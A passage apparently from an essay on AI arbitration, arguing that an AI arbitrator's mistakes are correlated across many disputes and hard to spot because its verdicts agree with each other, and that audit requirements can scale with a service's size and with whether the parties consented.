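Large numbers of cases also change the effect of a mistake. Suppose 100,000 disputes depend on the same clause about written orders. If a tenth of human arbitrators misread it, about 10,000 people lose wrongly, and anyone who compares the awards can see that they conflict. If a single AI system has a 10% chance of misreading the clause, the expected number of wrong verdicts is the same. But in practice it gets either none or all 100,000 wrong, and its verdicts agree with each other either way.

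A second AI system might not reveal the mistake, because *Generative Gap Filling* found much less disagreement between AI models than between people, even across model families. A company can correct a shared mistake everywhere at once, whereas it would have to retrain human arbitrators one by one. But somebody has to find the mistake first, and people who see consistent verdicts have little reason to look for one. AI verdicts can also change with the order of the arguments, so a company cannot assume that its system is free of the erratic errors that human judges make.

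This reply does not justify the same tests for every service. One that decides 50 disputes a year between consenting builders cannot supply a sample of 400 cases, and its mistakes harm few people. It could reasonably make do with a few planted cases and a clear notice that nobody has measured its error rate. Tribunal B wants to judge customers who never agreed to it, and it would handle so many cases that a full audit would be cheap, so these reasons for lighter testing do not apply to it.
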